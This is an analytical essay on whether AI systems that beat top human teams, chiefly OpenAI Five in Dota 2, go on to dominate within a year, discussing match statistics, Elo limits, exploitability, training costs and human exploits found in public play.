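# Whether AI systems that beat top human teams go on to dominate within a year

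## The inference, and what a victory does and does not show

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on competitive games since the field began. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, which OpenAI had trained for ten months, beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy a building in the opposing base.

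When an AI system beats one of the best teams, many observers infer that with more computing power and some further engineering it will soon beat every team, perhaps within a year. This inference has some force because newer systems improve mainly by self-play, playing enormous numbers of games against current and past copies of themselves. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that selects its next action from what it observes. Since self-play requires no human opponents, a developer can often improve the policy by using more training compute (the total computation that goes into training), while human teams have no comparable way to improve.

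### The argument and its premises

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who blogged about the Dota 2 project, argued for this inference more carefully than most. In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had beaten only amateurs, Irpan (2018) saw no plateau in the published skill curves. Since more training kept producing more skill, he concluded that the open question was how long success would take. He gave the system about a 50 percent chance of beating a professional team that August at The International, the game's world championship, but it lost there. After the match with OG eight months later, Irpan extended the argument to stronger teams. OG were no longer the consensus best team, and one ranking site had them eleventh by rating, but he thought this made no difference. In OpenAI's earlier bots and DeepMind's StarCraft II system AlphaStar, the step from semi-professional to professional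 level had come mostly from training time and steady small improvements. He therefore saw no reason why OpenAI Five could not beat teams such as Team Secret, Virtus.pro or Vici Gaming "with enough training time".

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues at OpenAI hypothesised that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams, provided that developers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it in parallel.

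Set out as an argument, with the one-year deadline attached, the inference runs as follows:

1. The victory reflects real strength. The system won because it plays better than the team, under conditions close to those of the normal game.
2. The system's strength is still rising, and more training will continue to raise it.
3. Someone will pay for that training.
4. No weakness that opponents can use reliably will survive it.
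5. Therefore the system will, within about a year, beat every human team nearly every time.

Irpan claimed less than this. His claim assumes enough training time, so a developer who stops training does not refute it. He also expected the system to have weaknesses, contrary to what the full argument requires. In the same post, he predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for a gimmicky tactic, that the system had trouble handling.

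### What "dominate" can mean

The conclusion that a system will dominate is also ambiguous. The system may be *favoured*, with a better than even chance against each team. It may be *near-certain* to win, with a chance of, say, 95 or 99 percent against any team. Or it may stay near-certain to win after opponents have studied its games, practised against it and shared what works. Only the last is dominance in the full sense, and chess programs now dominate people in this way.

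The gap between these claims came up on the day of the OG match. Irpan relays an interview in which OG's captain, Johan Sundstein (N0tail), said his team would surely win at least one game if it played five more, and would start winning "very very reliably" over 50 games. He later added that the system had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see. Sundstein could have been right about both the five games and the 50, even though OG lost both games that day. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one win in five independent games, a team needs about a 45 percent chance in each, and a team that good would still lose two in a row 30 percent of the time.

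*At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction between systems that outperform people in ordinary play and those that hold up when people look for exploits, such as chess systems. According to the post, a system can skip the stage at which people beat it with exploits, but not every system does. One reply in the thread adds that if a strong system fails 5 percent of the time, it matters in a contest where those failures lie, unlike in a task without an opponent, because an opponent may be able to steer play there.

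### Two wins

A 2–0 result only weakly supports the first premise. Let p be the system's chance of winning one game against the team it faced, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 looked equally likely before the match. After two wins, the probability density of p is 3p², and its mean is 0.75. The chance that p is below x is x³, so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on p is about 0.37. By the usual standard, two straight wins do not rule out that the system is the weaker side, since the chance that p is below one half is still one in eight. The probability that p exceeds 0.95 is only 14 percent, and the probability that it exceeds 0.99 is 3 percent.

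With the same uniform prior, a system would need 58 wins without a loss to raise the lower bound to 0.95, and 298 to raise it to 0.99, both more games than anyone plays in an exhibition match.

Taken alone, this understates the evidence for the inference, partly because OpenAI also announced private 2–0 wins over three other professional teams, which Irpan lists as Team Lithium, SG e-sports and Alliance. If we treat the four teams as equals and the list of results as complete, eight wins in eight games give an estimated win probability with a mean of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.72. That is good evidence that the system was favoured against teams of this class.

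The other reason comes from Irpan's 2018 post. He observed that only a narrow band of skill produces an even match, so he expected the contest at The International to be one-sided whichever side won. Someone who believes this should not start from a uniform prior. Suppose that before the match the system was equally likely to be one that wins 95 percent of games or one that wins 5 percent, with no other possibilities. Two wins then make the 95 percent rate about 360 times as likely as the 5 percent rate. On this view a short match is very informative, because it only has to show which side of the band the system is on. The view is plausible for a system that improves fast and passes through the human range in weeks. It is less plausible for professional teams, which study their opponents and close gaps, and even if correct, it concerns teams that meet the system for the first time.

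The match also used restricted rules. OpenAI Five and its opponents chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players control, and OpenAI removed a few items that let one player command several units at once. Professionals spend their careers on the full game. A victory under the narrower rules is direct evidence about play under those rules. Concluding that the system would win the unrestricted game requires a further assumption about how well its skill carries over, or how quickly it could learn the other hundred heroes. Berner and colleagues wrote that a win in one showmatch indicates a very high level of skill but "does not prove a broad understanding" of what the human community can present.

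### Ratings, and whether strength is still rising

Claims about rising strength nearly always rest on ratings. The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the expected score of the higher-rated player (the chance of winning, with a draw counting as half a win) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A system rated 2,900 has an expected score of 0.76 against a team rated 2,700 (d = 200). The expected score is 0.64 at d = 100 and 0.91 at d = 400. A lead of one point makes the system the favourite, but an expected score of 0.99 requires a lead of about 800 points, roughly the gap between the best human chess player and a good club player. A narrow first victory therefore gives little idea of how much further the system must improve before it is nearly certain to win.

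By this kind of measure, OpenAI Five was improving quickly. In its announcement after the OG match, OpenAI attributed the improvement since the defeats of August 2018 mainly to eight times more training compute. It reported that the new version won 99.9 percent of games against the old one, which corresponds to a gain of about 1,200 Elo points, and that it had hit no fundamental performance limits. OpenAI later trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the code. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five more than 98 percent of the time and was still improving when they stopped training it, whereas the original run had levelled off, apparently because of mid-course changes to the game and the network. This is about the strongest support the second premise could have, because the team had a better system within months, using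 a fifth of the computation.

All these figures compare the system with other versions of itself. Elo ratings are relative, so adding the same constant to every player's rating changes no prediction. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of the board game Hex, solves this on small boards, where a perfect program exists, by setting perfect play at zero and measuring all other play relative to it. Dota 2 has no such reference point. A rating that rises steadily against earlier versions does not show how far the system is from perfect play, or whether each gain also improves its play against human teams whose style no earlier version used.

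Elo's formula also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1. Applied to the figures above, the formula gives Rerun odds of roughly 49,000 to 1 against the August 2018 version, a number calculated from ratings rather than measured in games. The assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found violations among Go programs and even in records of human chess.

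Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* that ratings can mislead even when there are no cycles. In their example, the first of three players narrowly beats the other two, and the second crushes the third. If, for instance, the first player wins 55 percent of games against each of the others and the second wins 99 percent against the third, then over one game against each opponent the first expects 1.10 points and the second 1.44. Elo ratings follow these totals, so the second player is rated higher and favoured to beat the first, even though it loses to the first more often than not. In the same way, a game-playing system that demolishes thousands of amateurs can get a higher rating than a professional team that usually beats it.

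In games with cycles, a policy trained by self-play can also learn to beat its latest rival and forget how to beat an older one. Bertrand and colleagues mention that AlphaStar's developers ran into this problem in StarCraft II and responded by training against a league of past players. OpenAI took a milder precaution, playing 80 percent of training games against the current policy and 20 percent against older ones. Such measures protect a system against strategies that its earlier versions discovered, but not directly against a strategy that never arose in training.

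### Who pays

The third premise gets less attention than the others, probably because it is about the developer rather than the machine. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition within days of its win over OG. Training had by then used about 800 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer performing 10^15 operations a second for a day). The compute required does not fully explain the decision, since Rerun needed only about 150 petaflop/s-days. A more likely reason, though OpenAI did not give it in these terms, is that a developer gets most of the scientific credit and nearly all the publicity from its first victory over a world champion, and gains little more by beating the next ten teams. If that is right, the developer has the least reason to pursue dominance just after the victory that leads observers to expect it. A system that could dominate with another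 year of training may therefore never do so, because its developer stops.

### The best response

Suppose the money is there and ratings keep rising. What remains is whether opponents can still find a way to win reliably, and game theory has exact terms for this. A *best response* to a fixed policy is the strategy that does best against that policy in particular. A policy's *exploitability* is the amount it loses to a best response, compared with what perfect play would concede. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the quantity for one player as

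δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where π is the policy, b(π) is the best response to it, v(π, b(π)) is what the policy earns when the two meet, and v* is the value of the game under perfect play. They then average over both players' seats.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. Against this player, always throwing paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points. Always throwing rock averages zero and always throwing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response. Perfect play, which throws each a third of the time, loses nothing on average to any opponent, so the biased player's exploitability is 0.25.

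The bias need not show in ordinary results. Against a crowd that throws the three signs equally often, the biased player breaks even, as a perfect player would. Against a crowd that favours scissors, the biased player wins more often than not and would rise in any ranking. Ratings measure average-case strength, which, unlike exploitability, depends on which opponents a player faces. The player who always throws paper is very weak by general standards and loses every game to anyone who throws scissors. A strategy can be the best possible answer to one opponent and nearly worthless against the rest. Researchers call a policy trained solely to beat one opponent an *adversarial policy*.

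Timbers and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, an agent trained by a standard method lost an average of 0.72 points a game to a near-perfect strategy. An opponent playing the best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 points a game. By that standard the agent was slightly worse than one that chose its moves at random, which the head-to-head score did not show.

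Exploitability has its own defect as a measure for large games, as the same paper points out. A strong chess program with a single losing line of play is formally as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because each loses every game to its best response. The two differ in how hard the best response is to find, so Timbers and colleagues propose judging an agent by how much training a learner needs to exploit it. This is easier if the target is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns while people play against it. The learner can then treat the target as part of an environment with stable rules and use ordinary learning methods. Researchers later used this approach to find a trick that beats KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human.

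There is a respectable argument that training removes such holes by itself. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) summarises earlier research that describes many real games as shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among players at that level. Cycles are most common at medium skill, where the top is widest, and become rare near the best play. If self-play raises a system's skill, fewer strategies should be able to beat it without being better.

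The argument is sound but leaves two gaps. First, a system can be better than every human and still be far below the tip, at a level where no human has played and nobody knows how wide the spinning top is. Second, the picture describes cycles among players of similar skill, and does not rule out an otherwise weak player beating one particular strong policy. Dota 2 already had a precedent. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that a leading professional called the company's earlier one-against-one bot "unbeatable", and that visitors to a public event then beat it with odd tactics such as leading a train of computer-controlled soldiers around the map. In April 2019 OpenAI said it did not know to what extent the five-player system had the same problem.

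### Ninety-nine teams out of a hundred

In a hypothetical league of 100 teams, a frozen system beats 99 of them 99.5 percent of the time and always loses to the last. If it plays every team equally often, it wins (99 × 0.995 + 0) / 100, or 98.5 percent, of its games, which corresponds to a lead of more than 700 Elo points over the average opponent. A system that beats all 100 teams 98.5 percent of the time would have the same overall record.

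An evaluator would have trouble telling the two apart, because in eight games against opponents drawn at random, the chance of never meeting the hundredth team is 92 percent. The system's average win rate also depends on how often it plays each team. If half its games are against the hundredth team, the same system with the same policy wins just under 50 percent. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when players can't be ranked in a consistent order of strength, Elo ratings still converge, but to values that depend on how often each pair of players meets. Adding a few dozen more teams that play like the first 99 would also raise the system's average without any improvement in the system.

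The LessWrong reply about the missing 5 percent suggests identifying two opponents to expose the problem: the highest-ranked one that the system beats more than 40 percent of the time, and the lowest-ranked one that beats the system more than 60 percent of the time. In the imaginary league, the first might be the world champions, and the second is the hundredth team, which could be the worst in the league.

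The system still looks formidable while only the hundredth team has a method for beating it. As that method spreads, the system's average falls to about 90 percent when ten teams can use it, just under 50 percent when 50 can, and zero when all of them can, even though its policy hasn't changed. How fast this happens depends on whether others can copy the method from a recording or need years to learn it, and on how much they gain by learning it. It also depends on the developer, who can resume training to account for the method. In 2017, a professional took a game from OpenAI's one-against-one bot by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI added that purchase to the item choices allowed in training, and two days later the bot beat another leading professional ten games to none. Such a repair addresses a method that opponents have already found, but they can still look for others.

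## OpenAI Five: from amateur teams to the world champions

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. Each of the ten players controls one hero, which grows stronger as it gains experience and the player spends gold on items. Heroes fight alongside weak computer-controlled soldiers to destroy the towers that guard the enemy base, and then its central building. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. Before play begins, the two teams take turns choosing heroes, a stage called the draft. Some heroes combine well and others counter each other, so a team can lose the game because of a bad draft.

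OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go. Many of those decisions bring a benefit only minutes later. OpenAI wrote that it had expected planning that far ahead to require new algorithms, but found that an existing one worked at a large enough scale. This finding is partly why the win over OG encouraged predictions of dominance, since anyone with money can buy more computing power.

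### One network, five heroes

OpenAI ran five copies of the same neural network, one for each hero, with an extra input identifying the hero that each copy controlled. Most of the network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next. The final version had about 159 million parameters. The copies had no channel for sending each other messages, but one was probably of little use, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see and so all five copies received nearly the same inputs.

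At each step, the network read about 16,000 numbers directly from the game instead of from a screen. These included positions, health and the time until an ability was ready again. OpenAI took care to include only information that a human player could find, but a human has to click through menus to see some of it, while the network received all of it at once. The network's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see.

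Training started from random weights. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the network had predicted, and limits how far each update can move the policy. A win or loss arrives too late to teach much about any one of 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI added rewards along the way: 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks, minus 1 for a hero's death, a small fraction of a point for each unit of gold. From each hero's reward it subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes. To encourage teamwork, it then mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

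rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share their rewards equally. OpenAI started at 0.3, because individual rewards make it clearer early on which hero's action helped, and raised τ to 1 as the team improved.

The rewards used in training were only a stand-in for winning. Berner and colleagues report that a team member, while investigating an unrelated failure, set 128 leftover parameters to zero, and that the altered network won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered one. They believe training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate without raising the rewards. More training under the same rewards might therefore have failed to find some of the improvements that were still possible.

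OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. OpenAI chose among these versions using a score that fell whenever the current policy beat them, so versions that were still hard to beat came up more often. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength, their items and the health of a powerful monster called Roshan. It had learned the value of such variation from its earlier one-against-one bot. A test player had been beating that bot consistently but began to lose after OpenAI increased the random variation in training.

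### Surgery

Valve, the game's publisher, regularly changes the rules and the heroes, and OpenAI kept changing the network and its inputs. Normally each such change would mean training again from nothing. OpenAI instead used what it called surgery, which builds a larger network that at first behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx and OpenAI wants to add new inputs x′. It extends the weight matrix with zeros, so that

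ŷ = [W 0][x; x′] = Wx.

The new weights start at zero, so the output is initially the same as before, and further training changes them if the new inputs turn out to be useful. The method was only approximate when OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, because the new units feed back into the old ones. The team instead started those weights at random values small enough not to visibly worsen play.

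OpenAI performed more than twenty of these surgeries in ten months. It roughly estimated that the project would have taken 40 months if the team had started over each time. Surgery also let the team move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG.

### From amateurs to The International

OpenAI Five improved very quickly in the spring of 2018. On 23 April a version first beat a bot OpenAI had programmed by hand. In mid-May it split two games with a team of OpenAI employees of about median skill. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2018) reported that the next version beat the employees decisively, then won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players and two of three against a semi-professional team at the 99th. The company had expected to lose both series badly.

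These games used heavily simplified rules. Both sides played the same fixed heroes, and the rules excluded Roshan and the wards that players place to see distant parts of the map. OpenAI lifted these restrictions before its next public test, on 5 August. OpenAI Five faced five commentators and players at the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally, and won the first two games in 22 and 25 minutes.

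OpenAI Five had also begun to choose its own heroes. The network continuously estimated its chance of winning, so OpenAI computed that estimate for the first frame of each of the roughly 11 million possible line-ups. OpenAI then used a search to find the pick that would leave the system with the best chance after the opponents' strongest reply. For the third game, the audience deliberately drafted a bad line-up for the system. According to OpenAI (2018), the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent before the game began, and it lost in 36 minutes.

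Four days later OpenAI Five played three private games against Team Secret, a leading professional team. Team Secret surrendered the first after 17 minutes, then won the next two, which lasted 49 and 39 minutes. One would expect this pattern if professionals can adapt to the system within a few games, as OG's captain later said his team could, but three games are far too few to show that they can.

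The defeats at The International followed two weeks later. OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, in 51 minutes and to a team of Chinese star players in 45. A third party had chosen the heroes. OpenAI had also just given up a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, a unit that fetches items from the shop. The steady supply of healing items had let the system's heroes attack almost without pause. Six days before the first match, OpenAI started training with the normal single courier, which opponents can kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless rejects the courier change as the cause of the defeats and calls for more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic.

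OpenAI described both games as close and said its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. That counts against Irpan's forecast of a one-sided contest. Either the system happened to be inside his narrow band of skill in August 2018, or the band is wider than he supposed. If the band is wider, a short match is weaker evidence than his view implies.

### Twelve wins in a row

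After The International, OpenAI Five did not lose another game to a professional team, according to the complete list in Berner and colleagues. The list includes more wins than the 8–0 record that people usually quote. OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium three times in October 2018, SG Esports four times in January 2019, Alliance three times in February and OG twice on 13 April.

The extra games somewhat change the estimates of p, the system's chance of winning a single game. With the uniform prior used for the 2–0 result, the estimates change as follows.

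| Record | Mean of p | 95% lower bound on p | Chance that p exceeds 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 8–0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 37% |
| 12–0 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 49% |

Most of the increase in the estimate comes between two wins and eight. Twelve wins raise it only a little further, and even then the chance that the system would win at least 95 percent of its games is about even. The calculation treats the games as independent and the opponents as equal, and neither is quite true. For instance, two of the games against SG Esports were mirror matches, in which both sides play the same heroes. On the other hand, most of the wins came from earlier and presumably weaker versions of the system.

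None of the four teams, including eleventh-ranked OG, was clearly the best in the world, and the list contains no rematch with Team Secret. A system with a perfect record against good teams could still lose a fair number of games to a better one. For example, if the best team of the day would have beaten OG three times in four, a system that beats OG 93 percent of the time (odds of 13 to 1) would beat the best team about 81 percent of the time (odds of about 4.3 to 1). The three in four is a guess, and the calculation relies on Elo's assumption that odds multiply.

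OG chose its line-up in the opening game to target OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OG quickly killed three of the system's heroes about five minutes in, but by the 18th minute the network estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent. The second game was over in 21 minutes. The pseudonymous writer gwern complained that day that OG had never forced the system into the kind of long game it lost at The International, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had fixed that weakness. But two of the private games against Team Lithium, whose details OpenAI had not yet published, lasted more than 48 minutes, and the system won both. Long games alone were evidently no longer enough to beat it, though Lithium was not a team of OG's standing.

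### What the training cost

OpenAI Five had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the day it played OG. The version of 5 August 2018 had used 35, and the one that beat the employees in June had used 11. The run lasted ten months, but because of restarts and abandoned changes, only about 180 days of training counted towards the final system.

The published compute total covers only the processors that updated the network's weights, which accounted for roughly 30 percent of the money spent. A similar share went to processors that ran the network during practice games, another 30 percent to ordinary computers that ran the game itself, and the remainder to overheads. The total also leaves out whatever the team spent before its last restart. The whole project therefore cost at least three times as much as the published compute.

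Rerun, which ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019, needed only 150±5 petaflop/s-days, counted the same way. OpenAI tracked both systems with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On OpenAI's scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG, the world champions, scores 254. Rerun reached 210 after 13 days, 232 after 20, 245 after 33 and 258 after 42, which put it above the version that beat OG.

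Rerun needed less compute because its designers had learned from earlier mistakes which rewards, inputs and network to use. Even so, training went backwards at one point because of an expensive item that enemies can pick up if its owner dies. The compute used for Rerun is a poor guide to what a first attempt at a new game would require, but it is a better guide than the original run's compute to what another year on the same game would have brought.

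### How long until 99 percent?

On OpenAI's scale, a lead of 8.3 TrueSkill points means winning about 80 percent of games. To convert other leads we can use a normal model, in which each side's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve and the better performance wins. The chance of winning with a lead of d points is then

P = Φ(d / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is a constant. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.80, s is 8.3 / 0.84, or about 9.9. A 95 percent chance of winning needs a lead of about 16 points and a 99 percent chance about 23. (With Elo's curve, which has fatter tails, 99 percent would need 27 or 28.)

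Next we need a rate of improvement. The published rating curve rises steeply to about 200 and then more slowly. It has a bend near 600 petaflop/s-days, which Berner and colleagues attribute partly to a new action and a major game update at that point. A simpler measure is the April 2019 version's 99.9 percent win rate against the version that played at The International. Under the normal model, that is a gain of about 30 points in a little under eight months, or about 4 points a month.

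The system would have needed about six months from April 2019 to reach a 99 percent win rate against the best human team, under four assumptions: it was exactly level with that team at the start, human teams did not improve, it kept gaining 4 points a month, and points gained against earlier versions count equally against people.

The assumption of a steady monthly gain is doubtful because ratings tend to rise with the logarithm of total compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found roughly this pattern in a one-against-one version of Dota 2. The pattern broke down at the highest ratings, and they conjectured that the networks they trained have a maximum attainable rating. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found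 that an Elo-type rating rose by 220 to 240 points with each tenfold increase in compute in two single-player games, and that small runs predicted the ratings of much larger ones. They warn against expecting such laws in every environment, and their games have no opponents that adapt to the player.

If OpenAI Five improved by a fixed number of points with each doubling of compute, the 30 points it gained from an eightfold increase amount to 10 per doubling. Another 23 points would take 4.8 times the compute, or about 3,700 petaflop/s-days in all. OpenAI used about 87 petaflop/s-days a month between The International and the OG match, and at that pace the extra 2,900 would take nearly three years. If the system already beat the best team 81 percent of the time, as guessed above, the wait would be only about 14 months. But the 30-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the older version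 played the comparison games on an update of the game that it had not trained on.

Rerun's results suggest a much shorter time. By July 2019, three months after the OG match, Rerun had a 98 percent win rate against the final OpenAI Five, equivalent to a lead of about 20 rating points. This result deserves more weight than either extrapolation because OpenAI measured it. If ratings were all that mattered, a year was enough to reach a 99 percent win rate under the restricted rules. But the last of the assumptions is weak here, because the system that Rerun beat had learned from the same rewards by the same method and did not study Rerun between games. The published list of professional games includes none played by Rerun, so it is unknown whether its lead would have carried over to human teams.

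### What the match left out

The largest restriction was the limit of 17 heroes. One participant in the thread where gwern commented said that teams usually respond to a group attack by sending fast heroes to undefended parts of the map, and that the heroes best suited to this were not among the 17. If so, the rules removed a leading counter to OpenAI Five's usual style. Another noted that professionals had no reason to practise a 17-hero game that no tournament uses, so OG were unfamiliar with it, while OpenAI Five had played little else for 45,000 years of simulated time. Some concluded that the method could never handle the full game, but gwern replied that sceptics had been just as sure it would never get from one-against-one to five-against-five.

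Hand-written scripts also made some of the system's decisions. They fixed the order in which each hero bought items and learned abilities, chose which items it kept ready for use, and steered the courier. In matches, a given hero always aimed for the same main items, whatever the opponents did. Berner and colleagues think the system could have played better without the scripts, but left them in place because it was already winning.

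Opponents can plan against a fixed list of item purchases. OpenAI varied the items at random during training so that the system would encounter unusual purchases. However, the developers acknowledge that a team with random items is likely to play worse than one with carefully selected items. The system had therefore seen many unusual purchases, but few by a team that had a good reason for making them.

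### The price of a full hero pool

A larger hero pool takes more training mainly because each hero, and each pair of heroes, appears in a smaller share of games. If each team of five is a random draw from 17 heroes, a given hero appears on a given team in 29 percent of games, and a given pair appears together on that team in 7 percent. With 117 heroes, the figures are 4 percent and 0.15 percent, so the same number of games would give the system about a seventh as much practice with each hero and a fiftieth as much with each pair.

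The compute needed depends on how much of what the network learns with one hero carries over to others. OpenAI tested this in small training runs with hero pools of different sizes. Training with 80 heroes was about 0.8 times as fast as with 17, so reaching the same rating took about 25 percent longer. At that rate, training Rerun with 80 heroes would take under 200 petaflop/s-days. On this evidence, training a system to play the full game looks quite feasible.

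There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the runs covered only early training, as Berner and colleagues say. Second, to compare the runs fairly, OpenAI rated them all in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The test therefore measured how much 75 extra heroes slow down the learning of those five, not how well the system played the other 75.

OpenAI's one serious attempt to expand the hero pool was less successful. After The International, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the system reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones. It was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI had not found out why. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents in training, or that they might need more time to catch up with the heroes the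 system had already mastered.

The draft would also have needed a new method. Seventeen heroes can form 4,900,896 pairs of opposing teams, few enough to evaluate every one in advance. A pool of 117 heroes can form about 2 × 10¹⁶, more than four billion times as many. Irpan thought a learned drafting method could replace the exhaustive one, but saw this as one more reason OpenAI was unlikely to bother.

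### April 2019

He was right about that. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* reported that the OG match was the last public demonstration OpenAI had planned. OpenAI intended to keep using Dota 2 for research on learning from less data and on cooperation between people and AI, neither of which required beating more teams. It kept training the system while the public played against it online from 18 to 21 April, and switched it off on the 22nd, after 820±50 petaflop/s-days of compute. The original system therefore got nine more days after the match, while the inference depends on a year of further effort. OpenAI trained Rerun for eight weeks and stopped because it had confirmed that the final code could reproduce the original result.

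## What thousands of teams found when they could play OpenAI Five

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a bot to play Dota 2 one-against-one, with each side controlling a single hero, and took it to The International in August 2017 to play professionals. OpenAI reported in *Dota 2* (11 August 2017) that the bot was undefeated that week against several of the best players, including SumaiL, the top one-against-one player in the world.

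OpenAI's longer account, published five days later, describes more mixed results. On Monday a professional called Pajkatt beat the bot with an unusual early purchase, a magic wand, which restores health. On Thursday SumaiL lost six straight games to the newest version but won two of three against Wednesday's version. Three games are too few to prove much, but all three of the bot's Monday opponents, and Arteezy, who played it on Wednesday, had predicted that SumaiL could work out how to beat it.

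OpenAI also let visitors to the event play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. Some led the bot's soldiers around the map, collecting each new group as it appeared, until the bot's poorly defended tower fell. Others opened with two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made their hero much faster than the bot's. They got a quick first kill and then needed only one more to win. Several strong players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five hits with a spell called raze, which takes great skill. One player tried to distract the bot with a courier and failed.

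OpenAI expected repairs like the one for the magic wand to deal with the visitors' tricks. Self-play had removed another weakness without a repair of this kind. On the Wednesday, the developers noticed that the newest version lost a lot of health in the opening moments. It was luring its training opponents into attacking, and with more training the bot learned to counter the lure. It could learn this because copies of the bot were using the tactic against each other in training. They could not have discovered buying the wand early, because training did not allow that purchase, and apparently none had tried leading soldiers around the map.

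OpenAI did not think it could patch its five-player system against tricks one at a time. It wrote that the system would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### The Arena

At the end of the OG match, OpenAI announced that anyone would soon be able to play the system online. In a post two days later, OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn how far the system was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The public test, called the Arena, ran for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 until just before midnight on Sunday. People could play against OpenAI Five or alongside it in mixed teams. The limited pool of heroes still applied, and a public leaderboard recorded the results.

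Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. In 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, the human players left before the end, sometimes straight after a bad draft. Excluding those games raises the system's loss rate from 0.6 percent to 1.0 percent (42 of 4,117). The true loss rate is probably between the two, because most of the players who left were losing but a few left for technical or personal reasons.

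Some press reports mix these counts. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, alongside the 99.4 percent figure, which includes them. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports 42 winning teams, but 42 is the number of games OpenAI Five lost.

It took humans 459 games and a little over six hours to beat OpenAI Five for the first time in the Arena. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes. This loss is an exception to OpenAI Five's twelve straight wins over professional teams after The International, a count that excludes Arena games. We cannot simply add the loss to that count, because Alpha Red may also have lost games that weekend.

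Winning took a good deal of skill. According to GamesBeat, the 115 players on winning teams had an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI said in 2017 that 58 percent of all players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99 percent below 7,500. The Arena games therefore provide no evidence that ordinary players had anything like the tower trick that visitors used in 2017.

### Ten wins in a row

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row by split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack buildings in different places while avoiding group fights. Three lanes connect the two bases in Dota 2, and each side's soldiers march along them. A team that gathers all five heroes in one lane can usually win a fight there but leaves the other two open.

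ONE Esports describes how the team exploited this. The players killed enemy soldiers before they could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when no enemy soldiers are near, a rule called backdoor protection, so OpenAI Five's heroes could attack in force and still make little progress. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, attack a building and get away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the central building, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it, and they destroyed it quickly.

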